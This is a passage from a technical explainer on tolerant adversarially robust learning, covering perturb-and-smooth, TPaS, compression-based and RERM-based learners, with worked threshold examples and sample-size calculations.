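Other learners fail even when g is large. One such learner places its threshold at the rightmost perturbed example with label 1. It makes no errors on the perturbed sample, so it is a valid ERM. But that example lies inside the ball around −(1+g), which always contains points further to the right, and the threshold wrongly labels those points 0. The learner therefore has a robust loss of 1/2 on every sample that contains both labels. Symmetric smoothing again leaves the threshold where it is.

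A guarantee for perturb-and-smooth with an arbitrary ordinary learner therefore requires both empty space between the classes and perturbed examples that reach into that space.

### A larger ball without more room

Suppose we perturb the training data over a ball larger than the adversary's but leave the points at −1 and 1. With a perturbation radius of 1.1, examples from −1 fall between −2.1 and 0.1, and examples from 1 fall between −0.1 and 2.1. The two groups overlap between −0.1 and 0.1, where a perturbed example is equally likely to have either label.

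No threshold can fit these data perfectly, so the guarantee for a realizable learner no longer applies. An agnostic learner does no better, because several thresholds tie for the lowest ordinary error on the perturbed data. Moving t to the right within the overlap adds errors on examples from 1 and removes equally many on examples from −1. Every threshold from −0.1 to 0.1 therefore has the same ordinary error, 0.1/2.2, or about 4.5%, but only t = 0 is robust.

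*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) gives a related result. Above a critical noise level, some hypotheses that could fit the training data before smoothing can no longer fit it afterwards. The paper suggests this as one reason smoothed models lose accuracy. In the two-point example, the labels start to conflict once the perturbation radius exceeds 1.

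### Restoring the gap

Now suppose the adversary's radius is still 1, but the points are at −(1+γ) and 1+γ, and the learner perturbs the training data over open balls of radius 1+γ. These balls meet at 0 without overlapping, so the threshold at 0 has zero robust loss even at the larger radius, and the distribution is tolerantly realizable. The learner's output only has to withstand perturbations of less than 1, which it does whenever |t| ≤ γ.

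The perturbed examples now keep the ordinary learner's threshold in this range. Suppose at least one perturbed example lands between −γ and 0, and at least one between 0 and γ. The examples on the left have label 1 and those on the right have label 0, so every threshold that fits the sample lies between −γ and γ. One such threshold is at the rightmost example with label 1, the choice that failed at every distance when the perturbation radius was 1.

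The number of examples needed follows from the same calculation as for ordinary thresholds. A perturbed example comes from the left-hand point with probability 1/2 and then lands in the last stretch of length γ with probability γ/(2(1+γ)). Each of the two stretches therefore has probability

p = γ/(4(1+γ)).

The chance that at least one of the two stretches contains none of the m examples is at most 2(1 − p)^m. For γ = 0.1, p is 1/44, and this chance falls below δ = 0.05 once m reaches 161. With 161 examples, any ordinary learner that fits its sample perfectly will produce a threshold with zero robust loss at least 95% of the time.

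| Tolerance γ | Examples sufficient for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 161 |
| 0.01 | 1,489 |

For small γ, the number grows roughly in proportion to 1/γ, so it has no finite limit as γ approaches 0. This is consistent with the method failing at γ = 0.

The gap also fixes the vote at the edge of the ball. If z is less than 1 from x and z′ is at most γ from z, then z′ is less than 1+γ from x, so the smoothing region around any point the adversary can choose stays inside the ball over which the training data were spread. With γ = 0.1, that ball has length 2.2 and the smoothing region has length 0.2. The vote at z can be wrong only if the classifier mislabels at least half of the smoothing region, a length of 0.1, which is 1/22 of the ball. If the average error on the ball is below about 4.5%, the vote is therefore correct at every point the adversary can choose. Smoothing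 has no effect on thresholds, but it matters for classes whose errors can occur in the middle of a ball. The general theorem for perturb-and-smooth uses the same kind of calculation.

With tolerance, the learner's result on the original distribution, with points at −1 and 1, no longer counts as a failure, even though an adversary can still exploit the returned threshold on half of the inputs. At any radius above 1 the two balls overlap, so the benchmark rises from 0 to 1/2. The tolerantly realizable setting therefore excludes this distribution, and the agnostic setting allows a robust loss of 1/2 + ε, which every threshold between −1 and 1 satisfies.

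### Robust ERM solves the same example

The two-point example is easy for a learner that uses the original points and knows the adversary's radius. Once the sample contains both −1 and 1, only the threshold at 0 has zero robust loss on it, so robust ERM returns that threshold. A sample of m examples contains both points with probability 1 − 2^(1−m), which exceeds 95% when m ≥ 6. Robust ERM also solves the shifted and widened versions. The counterexample therefore shows that perturb-and-smooth fails without tolerance, but robust learning is still possible. Hanneke and Shaeiri confirm that it is possible for every class of finite VC dimension.

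Even the ordinary midpoint rule returns t = 0 if it receives the original points instead of perturbed ones. Random perturbation harms this learner by replacing two exact locations with noisy ones, but it helps other learners. On the original points, an ordinary ERM could return t = 0.9, which mislabels 45% of the ball around 1, whereas perturbed data would bring its threshold close to 0.

Pal and Sulam similarly find that the benefit of training on noisy data depends on the distribution. They study the ordinary error of smoothed classifiers, so their results do not directly cover robust loss, and they assume that training finds the best possible classifier for the data it receives. Adding noise to the training data always increases the ordinary error for some distributions in which the regions with label 1 lie far apart, but it can reduce the error for some in which those regions lie close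 together.

An ordinary learner is not enough for robust ERM, which has to minimize the worst-case error over the whole ball. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) shows how to build a robust learner from an ordinary one when each point has at most k perturbations. The algorithm adds every perturbation of every training example to the data and calls the ordinary learner repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the points that the latest classifier got wrong. A majority vote over the classifiers then labels every perturbation in the training data correctly. The number of calls grows roughly with the square of log k, while the number of training examples needed does not depend on k.

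They also prove that, for arbitrary perturbation types, the number of calls to an ordinary learner must grow with k, so no fixed number is enough. For every sufficiently large k, they construct a perturbation type for which any such method needs at least log k / log(2/ε) calls to some ordinary learner, unless the training sample is enormous. With a million perturbations per point and ε = 0.1, this is at least five calls, while perturb-and-smooth makes only one. The lower bound uses specially constructed perturbation sets, not balls, so it does not by itself imply that perturb-and-smooth fails on the line.

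## How does a gap between the two radii make the smoothing learner provable?

In the threshold example, the gap between the radii kept every smoothing region inside the ball where the learner drew its perturbed training points. Ashtiani and colleagues generalized this observation into a theorem covering every class of finite VC dimension and many measures of distance, and named the algorithm Tolerant Perturb-and-Smooth (TPaS).

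### The algorithm

TPaS is perturb-and-smooth with both radii dependent on the tolerance parameter γ. For each training example (x, y), it draws one random point from V(x), the ball of radius (1+γ)r. It runs the ordinary learner once on these perturbed examples to get a classifier h, then smooths h over balls W(z) of radius γr to get h̄.

Drawing a single point per example keeps the perturbed examples independent. They form an i.i.d. sample from a new distribution P′, obtained by drawing (x, y) from P and replacing x with a random point of V(x). The ordinary learner's guarantee therefore applies directly to P′. Several draws around the same x would be correlated, so the standard guarantee would not cover them.

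Smoothing alone would not be enough, because it can make an accurate classifier inaccurate. In *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, Głuch and Urbanke (2019) describe two discs of radius 1 in the plane, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with a different label for each. Their classifier gives the left-hand label inside the left disc and the right-hand label everywhere else, so it makes no errors on the data. They then smooth it by taking a majority vote over random Gaussian shifts of the input. Once the standard deviation of the shifts exceeds about 1.48, the vote gives the right-hand label everywhere, and the error rises from 0 to 1/2. This happens because the vote depends on labels outside the discs, which the data did not constrain. TPaS avoids this by placing training points throughout V(x) and keeping the vote inside V(x).

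### How much of the large ball does a small ball fill?

In d-dimensional Euclidean space, multiplying the radius of a ball by s multiplies its volume by s^d. W(z) therefore fills a share

(γr)^d / ((1+γ)r)^d = (1+1/γ)^(−d)

of V(x). The radius r cancels, which is why the sample size will not depend on it. With γ = 0.1, the small ball is one eleventh as wide as the large one. It fills 1/121 of a disc in the plane, but only about one part in 2.6 × 10^10 of a ball in ten dimensions.

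The theorem also covers other metric spaces, which are sets with a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Such a space may have no coordinates, so its dimension needs another definition. The doubling dimension is log₂ M, where M is the smallest number such that M balls of half the radius can cover any ball. Two half-length intervals cover an interval, so the line has doubling dimension 1. Covering a disc takes seven discs of half the radius, so the plane has doubling dimension log₂ 7, or about 2.8. For d-dimensional Euclidean space, the doubling dimension is at least d, because the smaller balls must together have at least the volume of the ball they cover. Głuch and Urbanke state that it is at most 3d.

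*Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) points out that low doubling dimension is a more general property than low Euclidean dimension. For TPaS, however, the relevant d is that of the space in which the adversary can move. If the adversary can change every pixel of a photograph independently, V(x) has as many dimensions as the image has pixels, even if photographs themselves lie close to some low-dimensional surface.

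Drawing a random point from a ball also requires a notion of volume. A doubling measure μ gives every ball a positive, finite size, and doubling a ball's radius multiplies its size by at most a fixed constant C. Ordinary volume is a doubling measure on d-dimensional Euclidean space, with C = 2^d. Luukkainen and Saksman proved that every complete metric space (one with no missing limit points) of finite doubling dimension has a doubling measure, and *Existence of doubling measures via generalised nested cubes* (2010) gives a simpler proof. TPaS uses μ to draw points from V(x) and to weigh the votes in W(z). Ashtiani and colleagues assume access to a sampling oracle, a subroutine that supplies these random draws. Efficient implementations exist for the usual distances on coordinates.

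In a general space, comparing V(x) with W(z) takes a detour, because the two balls have different centres. V(x) lies inside the ball of radius 2(1+γ)r around z. Doubling the radius of W(z) about log₂(2(1+1/γ)) times, rounded up, produces a ball at least that large, and each doubling multiplies the measure by at most C. Since μ can be chosen so that C is at most 2^(cd) for a universal constant c, the result is a bound of the form (c₁(1+1/γ))^(c₂d). Ashtiani and colleagues fold c₁ and c₂ into a single constant ζ:

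μ(V(x)) ≤ (1+1/γ)^(ζd) · μ(W(z)).

This step requires an upper limit on γ, but the limit can be loose. As γ grows, 1+1/γ approaches 1, so no fixed power of it could absorb a constant such as c₁ = 2 for every γ. In Euclidean space, c₁ and c₂ are both 1, so ζ = 1 for every γ, and d can be the ordinary dimension. The doubling dimension also gives a valid bound there, but a looser one. In the plane with γ = 0.1, it gives a factor of about 840, while the exact ratio is 121.

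### The ball-containment lemma

Let

λ = (1/3) · (1+1/γ)^(−ζd).

The lemma states that if h mislabels at most a share λ of V(x), then it mislabels at most one third of W(z) for every z in U(x).

The proof starts from the containment seen in the threshold example: by the triangle inequality, W(z) lies entirely inside V(x).

Now let E be the set of points in V(x) that h mislabels. The part of E inside W(z) cannot be larger than E itself, so the share of W(z) that h mislabels is at most

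μ(E)/μ(W(z)) = [μ(E)/μ(V(x))] · [μ(V(x))/μ(W(z))] ≤ λ · (1+1/γ)^(ζd) = 1/3.

One third is a minority, so the vote at z produces the correct label y. This holds for every z in U(x), so the smoothed classifier has zero robust loss on (x, y).

In the plane with γ = 0.1, the lemma applies if h errs on at most 1/363 of the large disc, or about 0.28%.

The bound is nearly tight. All of h's errors could fall inside a single W(z), and errors on slightly more than half of that region are enough to flip the vote there. A sharper argument could therefore replace the 1/3 in λ with something closer to 1/2, but it could not improve the dependence on γ and d in Euclidean space.

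### From one ball to the whole distribution

The main theorem, Theorem 5.2 in the paper, concerns tolerantly realizable distributions. With probability at least 1 − δ, TPaS achieves a robust loss of at most ε at radius r from a sample of size

m = O( (v + log(1/δ))/ε · (1+1/γ)^(ζd) ).

The derivation applies the ordinary learner's guarantee to the perturbed data and then uses the lemma. Let e(x, y) be the share of V(x) that h mislabels.

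1. On a tolerantly realizable distribution, H contains hypotheses whose robust loss at the larger radius is zero or as close to zero as we like. Their ordinary error on perturbed data is no higher, so P′ is realizable in the ordinary sense.
2. Given enough examples, the ordinary learner returns an h whose error on P′ is at most some small ε₀, with probability at least 1 − δ. That error is the average of e(x, y) over P.
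3. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most ε₀ reaches λ with probability at most ε₀/λ. If it did so more often, those cases alone would push the average above ε₀.
4. For all other examples, e(x, y) is below λ, and the lemma makes the smoothed classifier robustly correct. Hence L^r(h̄) ≤ ε₀/λ.
5. Setting ε₀ = λε makes the right-hand side equal to ε. The ordinary sample size at accuracy λε is of order (v + log(1/δ))/(λε), which is the bound in the theorem because 1/λ = 3(1+1/γ)^(ζd).

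Halfspaces in the plane have v = 3. With γ = 0.1, ε = δ = 0.05 and the constant hidden in the O-notation set to 1, ordinary learning needs about 120 examples and TPaS needs about 43,500. TPaS needs more because the ordinary learner it runs has to bring its error on the perturbed data down to 0.05/363, or about 0.014%.

The stated sample size is for an ordinary learner with the optimal rate, such as Hanneke's. With ERM, the standard bound multiplies v by log(1/ε₀), which is log(1/ε) plus a term that grows linearly with d. This extra factor is small compared with the exponential factor.

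The theorem also shows that, with tolerance, a single call to the ordinary learner is enough for balls in Euclidean space, even though they contain infinitely many points. Montasser and colleagues had shown that, for some perturbation types with k points per set, the number of calls must grow with k.

### Where the assumptions enter

| Assumption | Role in the proof | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant realizability | makes the perturbed data realizable for H | the learner may be unable to reach error λε |
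| Finite v | lets an ordinary learner reach error λε | no sample size works for every distribution |
| Finite doubling dimension | limits the ratio of V(x) to W(z) | the ratio may have no upper limit |
| γ > 0 | gives W(z) a definite share of V(x) | λ has no positive value |
| Known r and γ | sets the sizes of the balls | W(z) may reach outside the training region |

As γ tends to 0, the containment still holds, because W(z) shrinks towards the point z, which lies in U(x). The volume comparison fails because W(z) fills a vanishing share of V(x), so λ tends to 0 and the sample size in the theorem tends to infinity. If the smoothing radius stayed fixed at some w > 0 while the training balls shrank to radius r, the volume comparison would hold but the containment would fail, as in the threshold counterexample.

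On the line, the factor (1+1/γ)^d is 1+1/γ. This agrees with the earlier calculation for thresholds, where the number of examples grew roughly in proportion to 1/γ.

### How large is the factor?

The factor (1+1/γ)^d in Euclidean space grows quickly with the dimension:

| Tolerance γ | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 59,049 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 121 | 2.6 × 10^10 |
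| 0.01 | 101 | 10,201 | 1.1 × 10^20 |

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784. Even with γ = 1, which doubles the radius, the factor is about 10^236. The factor stays below a constant only if γ grows in proportion to d. Setting γ = d keeps it below e ≈ 2.72, but the best hypothesis then has to withstand perturbations d + 1 times as large as the adversary's. Ashtiani and colleagues concede that the method is unusable on high-dimensional Euclidean data.

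A small example, which is not in the paper, shows that the exponential factor does not come from a wasteful proof. Suppose each hypothesis in H gives label 1 inside one ball of radius γr and label 0 everywhere else, so v = d + 1 in Euclidean space. Suppose also that all the probability is on a single point x with label 0. A hypothesis whose ball lies far from x has zero robust loss at the larger radius, so the distribution is tolerantly realizable.

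Suppose the ordinary learner is an ERM that returns the small ball centred at x whenever no perturbed example has landed in it. An ERM may do this because that hypothesis makes no errors on the sample, but the vote at x is then unanimously wrong and the robust loss is 1. Each perturbed example lands in the ball with probability (1+1/γ)^(−d). For γ = 0.1, a 95% chance of at least one hit requires 361 examples in the plane and about 78 billion in ten dimensions. The theorem allows any ordinary PAC learner, including this one, so a better proof could not remove the exponential factor. A more careful rule for choosing among the hypotheses that fit the data might avoid it.

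Głuch and Urbanke found a similar amplification for a vote that weights nearby points by how likely the data distribution is to produce them. They construct a classifier in d dimensions whose ordinary error is exponentially small in d, but whose smoothed version errs on a constant fraction of inputs. This shows that a vote can spread a tiny error over a large region, but it is not a lower bound for TPaS because the construction does not involve training on perturbed data.

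Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that when perturbation regions can have any shape, a learner that can explore them only by drawing random points from them may need on the order of (D/γ)^d draws. In this bound, D is the largest diameter of a region and γ is a distance, not a ratio. The bound does not apply to balls of known radius. For balls, Ashtiani and colleagues in 2025 reused the containment argument in a different learner, whose sample size grows only with the logarithm of (1+1/γ)^d.

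### Why the proof fails in the agnostic setting

Without tolerant realizability, the ordinary learner can only approach the lowest error in H on the perturbed data. That error is at most the benchmark L^R(H), where R = (1+γ)r, because a hypothesis that is robustly correct on (x, y) makes no errors anywhere in V(x). An agnostic learner therefore returns an h with average error at most L^R(H) + ε₀. Markov's inequality and the lemma then give

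L^r(h̄) ≤ (L^R(H) + ε₀)/λ = 3(1+1/γ)^(ζd) · L^R(H) + ε.

The tolerant requirement has the same form, but its multiplier on the benchmark is 1. In the plane with γ = 0.1, the multiplier here is 363, so the bound is vacuous once the benchmark reaches 0.28%. More data can't remove this problem as it can in the realizable case, because the large factor now multiplies L^R(H) as well as ε₀, and more data reduces only ε₀.

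The algorithm can fail in this way too, as another example outside the paper shows. Take 100 points in the plane, far apart, all with label 0 and equally likely, and let γ = 0.1. The class contains just two hypotheses:

- Hypothesis A gives label 1 throughout V(x) for one of the 100 points, and label 0 elsewhere.
- Hypothesis B gives label 1 on a disc of radius 0.1r centred at distance r/2 from each of the 100 points, and label 0 elsewhere.

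Hypothesis A has a robust loss of 0.01 at both radii, so the benchmark is 0.01. Hypothesis B has a robust loss of 1, since the adversary can reach a mislabelled disc from every point. On perturbed data, though, A errs 1% of the time and B only about 0.83% (1/121), so with enough examples ordinary ERM almost certainly chooses B. Smoothing does not help, because every vote at the centre of each mislabelled disc is for label 1.

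TPaS therefore has a robust loss of 1, while the tolerant requirement is a loss of at most 0.01 + ε, and more data only makes this outcome more certain. The ordinary learner selects many small errors over a few large ones, whereas robust ERM at the larger radius would select A.

### Prediction by random sampling

To train, TPaS draws one random point per example and runs the ordinary learner once, so training is computationally efficient in the sample size whenever the ordinary learner is. Prediction is harder because h̄(z) depends on the share of W(z) that h labels 1, and there is usually no formula for that share when h is complicated.

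Ashtiani and colleagues suggest estimating the exact vote by drawing n random points from W(z), evaluating h at each and returning the majority label. For one test point, a number of draws proportional to log(1/δ) is enough to match the exact vote's label with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the exact vote is not close to a tie.

The lemma guarantees that margin on the inputs that matter by bounding the error share at one third, although any share below one half would make the exact vote correct. If h mislabels at most a third of W(z), the sampled vote is wrong only when the observed share of errors exceeds the true share by at least 1/6. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, this happens with probability at most e^(−n/18).

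| Chance of a wrong vote at one point | Draws sufficient |
|---|---|
| 5% | 54 |
| 0.1% | 125 |
| one in a million | 249 |

These numbers depend on neither d nor γ, so only the training sample has to be exponentially large. Each draw requires one evaluation of h, so a prediction with 125 draws takes about 125 times as much computation as a prediction from h itself. Covering many test points at once takes only modestly more draws per point. With 303 draws per point, the chance of any wrong vote among a million test points with this margin is at most 5%.

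The calculation assumes that the program makes fresh draws after the adversary chooses z. If the adversary knew the draws in advance, it could search the infinitely many points of U(x) for one where they gave the wrong majority, and a bound for one point at a time would no longer be enough to guarantee robustness.

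## Can the exponential cost in dimension be avoided?

The sample size of TPaS grows like (1+1/γ)^d because its ordinary learner must reach an error far below ε. Ashtiani and colleagues also proved guarantees for three learners whose sample size grows only with the logarithm of this power, d log(1+1/γ). For γ = 0.1 and d = 10, the power is 11^10, or about 26 billion, while its natural logarithm is about 24.

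All three learners call robust ERM instead of an ordinary learner. They save examples but need a much more powerful subroutine.

### A guarantee from compressing the sample

Ashtiani and colleagues published a learner based on sample compression in the same 2023 paper as TPaS. A compression scheme consists of two functions, a compressor and a decompressor. The compressor takes a labelled sample of any size and selects at most k examples from it. The decompressor turns those examples into a classifier. The scheme is correct for H if, whenever some hypothesis in H fits the sample perfectly, the resulting classifier also fits the whole sample perfectly, including the examples that the compressor discarded.

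Thresholds on the line have a scheme with k = 1. The compressor keeps the rightmost example with label 1, and the decompressor places the threshold there. If no example has label 1, the compressor keeps any example, and the decompressor returns the classifier that gives label 0 everywhere.

Compression leads to a guarantee on new data because the discarded examples act as a test set. Suppose we fix k positions in a sample of size m. The classifier built from the examples at those positions does not depend on the other m − k examples. If its robust loss exceeds ε, the chance that it is robustly correct on all the others is at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). There are at most m^k ways to choose the positions, so the chance that any choice produces such a misleading classifier is at most m^k · e^(−ε(m−k)). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

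robust loss ≤ (k ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − k).

With k = 10, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7.3%. The VC dimension of the robust losses does not appear in it.

A tolerant compression scheme meets a weaker requirement. It only has to work for samples on which some hypothesis in H has zero robust loss at the larger radius (1+γ)r, and the decompressed classifier only needs zero robust loss on the sample at radius r.

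### Boosting on the inflated sample

To build such a scheme, the compressor replaces each training point x with the whole ball V(x) and gives every point of the ball the label of x. Overlapping balls cannot have conflicting labels, because some hypothesis in H labels all of them correctly. Let D be the distribution that picks one of the m balls at random and then a random point inside it. Let β be the error share that the ball-containment lemma allows:

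β = (1/3) · (1+1/γ)^(−ζd).

Each ball has 1/m of the probability under D. A classifier with error at most β/m under D therefore errs on at most a fraction β of each ball, and smoothing it gives zero robust loss at radius r on the training sample.

The compressor finds this classifier by boosting, a method that combines many weak hypotheses into an accurate vote:

1. It selects a finite set of points that represents the inflated sample closely.
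2. In each round, it gives more weight to points that earlier hypotheses tended to get wrong, and finds a hypothesis in H with a weighted error of at most 1/3.
3. After T rounds, it takes the majority vote of the T hypotheses.

The error of the vote on the finite set is at most e^(−T/18), so after T = 18 ln(2m/β) rounds it is at most β/(2m). The finite set approximates D closely enough to guarantee that the vote's error under D is at most β/m.

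The power of d turns into a factor at this point, because the number of rounds depends on

ln(1/β) = ln 3 + ζd ln(1+1/γ).

In Euclidean space with γ = 0.1, each extra dimension divides β by 11. TPaS would need 11 times as many examples to compensate, whereas boosting needs only about 43 more rounds.

The compressor still has to describe each weak hypothesis using training examples. For any weighting of the finite set, there are about v points in it such that every hypothesis in H that labels them correctly has a weighted error of at most 1/3. Each of these points lies in the ball around a training example but is usually not a training example itself, so the compressor stores the training example instead. The decompressor runs robust ERM at the larger radius on the stored examples, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The resulting hypothesis is correct throughout the balls around those examples,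 including at the chosen points, so its weighted error is at most 1/3.

The whole vote takes about v ln(m/β) stored examples. The decompressor rebuilds the T hypotheses, takes their majority vote and smooths the result. In the tolerantly realizable setting, this gives a sample size of

m = Õ( (v·ζd·ln(1+1/γ) + ln(1/δ))/ε ),

where Õ hides constants and further logarithmic factors.

These hidden factors are large. For halfspaces in ten dimensions, v = 11. If γ = 0.1, ε = δ = 0.05, and each weak hypothesis takes 3v stored examples, the vote contains about 750 hypotheses, and the compression bound falls to 0.05 at about 8 million examples. TPaS would need about 22 trillion examples, even with its hidden constant set to 1.

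The construction reduces the number of examples needed, but not necessarily the computation. The proof's bound on the size of the finite set is proportional to 1/β², which is about 6 × 10^21 in this example. The learner can generate these points inside the balls it already has, so they need no new labels. But a program that followed the proof literally would have to process every point, so its running time would still depend exponentially on d.

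Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had already combined boosting with compression in 2019, for arbitrary perturbation sets and without tolerance. Their vote had to be correct at every point of every perturbation set. The number of hypotheses this takes depends on the dual VC dimension (the VC dimension with the roles of points and hypotheses swapped), which can be exponential in v. With tolerance, the vote can be wrong on a small share of each ball because smoothing removes those errors. In 2023 this improved exponentially in v on the best non-tolerant bound, but Hanneke and Shaeiri have since reported a linear dependence on v without tolerance.

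### Reaching the agnostic setting

Compression also works in the agnostic setting, where TPaS can fail. The learner first finds the largest subset of the sample on which some hypothesis in H has zero robust loss at the larger radius. It then builds a classifier with zero robust loss at radius r on that subset. Ashtiani and colleagues build this classifier by boosting a tolerant learner for the realizable setting, which they run each time with ε = δ = 1/3.

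The classifier's robust loss on the full sample is at most the fraction of examples left out. That fraction equals the lowest robust loss any hypothesis in H achieves on the sample at the larger radius, so the multiplier on the benchmark is 1, as tolerant learning requires. The sample size is the same as before, except that ε² replaces ε in the denominator.

In the 100-point example from the previous section, TPaS chose hypothesis B, which mislabels a small disc near every point. If the sample contains each point once, the compression learner keeps 99 of the 100 points, because hypothesis A is robustly correct on those 99, while B is not robustly correct on any point.

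### Robust ERM followed by smoothing

In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues replaced the whole boosting procedure with a single call to robust ERM, which they abbreviate to RERM. Their RERM-and-Smooth algorithm has two steps:

1. Run robust ERM on the training sample at the larger radius (1+γ)r to get a hypothesis ĥ in H.
2. Output the smoothed version of ĥ, using balls W(z) of radius γr.

The algorithm does not perturb the training data. Robust ERM considers every point of V(x), so it needs only one example to rule out a hypothesis that mislabels a small ball around x. In ten dimensions, TPaS could need billions of perturbed examples to rule out the same hypothesis.

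However, ĥ may not be robust on new data, because uniform convergence can fail for robust loss. The proof uses η-nets to show that ĥ's undetected errors are usually too small to affect the smoothing vote.

For η between 0 and 1, a finite set C(x) of points in V(x) is an **η-net** for H if every hypothesis in H that gives the same label to at least a fraction η of V(x) also gives that label to at least one point of C(x). A hypothesis in H that is wrong on at least a fraction η of V(x) is therefore wrong on at least one point of C(x).

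For thresholds on the line, the two ends of the interval V(x) form an η-net for every η > 0. A threshold that gives label 1 to any part of the interval also gives it to the left end, and the same holds for label 0 and the right end.

Two points per ball are also enough for the class that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro built. Each hypothesis in that class gives label 1 to at most one point in each ball, so at least one of any two points has label 0, and label 1 covers none of the ball's volume. This net misses the isolated errors that gave the robust losses a large VC dimension, but smoothing removes those errors anyway.

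For a general class, about v/η points are enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

**The chain of inequalities.** Set η = (1/3)(1+1/γ)^(−d), so that in Euclidean space W(z) fills a share 3η of V(x). Write L^C for the expected robust loss when the adversary can only choose points in C(x). For every h in H,

L^U(smoothed h) ≤ L^C(h) ≤ L^V(h).

The second inequality holds because C(x) lies inside V(x). For the first, suppose the smoothed classifier gives the wrong label at some z in U(x). Then:

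- h is wrong on at least half of W(z), because it lost the vote there.
- W(z) lies inside V(x) and fills a share 3η of it, so h is wrong on at least a share 3η/2 of V(x).
- This is more than η, so h is also wrong at some point of C(x).

Whenever the smoothed classifier incurs a robust loss at radius r, h therefore incurs a loss on the finite set as well.

**From the chain to a sample size.** Suppose every C(x) has at most k points, with k of order v/η. The robust losses for these finite sets then have VC dimension of order at most v log k, by the bound of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. With a sample of size

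m = Õ( (v(log v + d log(1+1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε ),

every hypothesis in H with zero loss on the finite sets in the sample has L^C at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the tolerantly realizable setting, ĥ is one of these hypotheses, because it is correct throughout V(x) for every training point x. The chain then gives L^U(smoothed ĥ) ≤ ε.

The exponential factor now appears inside log k. For halfspaces in ten dimensions with γ = 0.1, the net for each ball has roughly 860 billion points, but ln k is only about 27. With ε = δ = 0.05 and the hidden constants and logarithmic factors set to 1, the sample size is about 6,100. This figure shows the order of magnitude and is not a guarantee.

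### Why the learner never builds the nets

The finite nets C(x) appear only in the analysis. Each C(x) is a subset of V(x), so a hypothesis with zero loss on all of V(x) also has zero loss on C(x), and robust ERM doesn't need to construct the nets. This is useful because the right net depends on H and can be far too large to store.

The argument seems to fail in the agnostic setting, where the hypothesis with the lowest robust loss on the balls may not have the lowest loss on the nets. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore analyse a variant that minimizes the loss on the nets directly, and note that this learner needs access to the nets.

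A short argument, not in their paper, shows that the original algorithm is enough with a sample of order (v log k + log(1/δ))/ε². Let h* be a fixed hypothesis in H whose expected robust loss at the larger radius is within ε of the benchmark L^V(H).

1. On the sample, the loss of ĥ on the nets is at most its loss on the balls, which is at most the loss of h* on the balls.
2. The loss of h* on the sample is within ε of its expected loss, with high probability. This is an average for a single fixed hypothesis, so it does not require uniform convergence.
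3. Uniform convergence does hold for the losses on the nets, so L^C(ĥ) is within ε of its value on the sample.

Together with the chain, these steps give

L^U(smoothed ĥ) ≤ L^C(ĥ) ≤ L^V(H) + 3ε.

Running the argument with ε/3 gives the tolerant requirement. The learner only has to keep the loss on the nets below the benchmark for the full balls, so it does not have to minimize that loss.

### Rounding to a grid

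Ashtiani and colleagues also give an agnostic learner, RERM-and-Discretize, that replaces the smoothing vote with rounding. It uses a set G of points spread across the whole space so that every input is within γr of some point in G. An evenly spaced grid will do. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each training point x, list the grid points that lie in V(x).
2. Run robust ERM on the training sample, with the adversary limited to these grid points, to get a hypothesis ĥ in H.
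3. Give each new input z the label that ĥ gives to the grid point nearest to z.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Suppose the output mislabels some z in U(x), and let z′ be the grid point nearest to z. Then ĥ mislabels z′. Since z is at most r from x and z′ is at most γr from z, the distance from x to z′ is at most (1+γ)r. So z′ is one of the grid points in V(x), and ĥ has already incurred a loss there. Writing L^G for the robust loss on the grid points, we get

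L^U(rounded h) ≤ L^G(h) ≤ L^V(h)

for every classifier h. Robust ERM on the grid has a loss of at most L^G(H) + ε, and L^G(H) ≤ L^V(H), so the output satisfies the tolerant requirement in the agnostic setting too. The proof does not use volumes, nets or a majority vote.

On the line with r = 1 and γ = 0.1, the grid points can be 0.2 apart. Suppose the training points are −1.5 with label 1 and 1.5 with label 0, and robust ERM returns the threshold at 0.39. The grid point at 0.2 has label 1 and the one at 0.4 has label 0, so rounding moves the boundary to 0.3. Rounding never moves a threshold by more than γr, which is 0.1 here.

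In d-dimensional Euclidean space, a grid with spacing 2γr/√d is fine enough, and V(x) contains at most ((1+1/γ)√d + 1)^d of its points. The logarithm of this number is of order d(log(1+1/γ) + log d), so the sample size is

m = Õ( (v·d(log(1+1/γ) + log d) + log(1/δ))/ε )

in the tolerantly realizable setting, with ε² in place of ε in the agnostic setting.

Ashtiani and colleagues describe this as slightly better than the bound for RERM-and-Smooth because it has no log v term. But it has a log d for every dimension, because it counts all the grid points in a cube around V(x). A closer count, which is not in the paper, compares the volume of a slightly larger ball with that of one grid cell and gives at most (2.1(2+1/γ))^d points, which removes the log d term. For halfspaces in ten dimensions with γ = 0.1, V(x) holds about 6 trillion grid points. The logarithm of that number is about 29, compared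 with about 27 for the nets, so the two sample sizes are similar. The program can also find the nearest grid point easily by rounding each coordinate.

Rounding also makes prediction cheap. RERM-and-Discretize evaluates ĥ once per input, whereas RERM-and-Smooth has to estimate a vote from many random draws.

### Replacing labels with unlabelled examples

Inputs are often easier to collect than labels, as with medical images that a specialist has to read. Ashtiani and colleagues use the grid to build a semi-supervised learner, which receives a small labelled sample and a large unlabelled one.

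The number of labels depends on a robust version of the VC dimension. Let v_V be the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way, with each label holding across the point's whole ball V(x). This is never more than v and can be much smaller. For example, if the balls around every two inputs overlap, v_V is at most 1, because no hypothesis can robustly give two inputs different labels.

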